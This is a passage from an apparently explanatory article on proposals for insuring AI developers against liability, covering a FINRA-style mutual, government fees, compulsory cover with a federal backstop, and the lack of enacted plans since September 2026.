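The Lawfare proposal offers a compromise based on finance. FINRA, the stockbrokers' own organisation, writes binding rules for its members, which the government must approve and can change. If an AI mutual worked similarly, its members could still vote down a costly training rule, but a regulator could impose it anyway. A government fee avoids the problem, because officials would have to build up some expertise to run it. Compulsory cover and a federal backstop might avoid it too, if officials saw the insurer's findings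 and not only a certificate.

### Action since September 2026

None of the six plans appears to have become law since Trout, Kvist and Dattani published theirs, and no group of developers appears to have announced a mutual. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* said in the autumn that the competing bills in Congress were unlikely to advance soon. September's White House accord and California's new audit law are both voluntary.

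Some industry officials have called for a government backstop, according to Hindustan Times. But Mondaq reports that others in industry and government oppose any shield from liability because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked at setting up captives, which is the clearest sign of what the companies themselves prefer. Trout's compulsory scheme would not accept captives.
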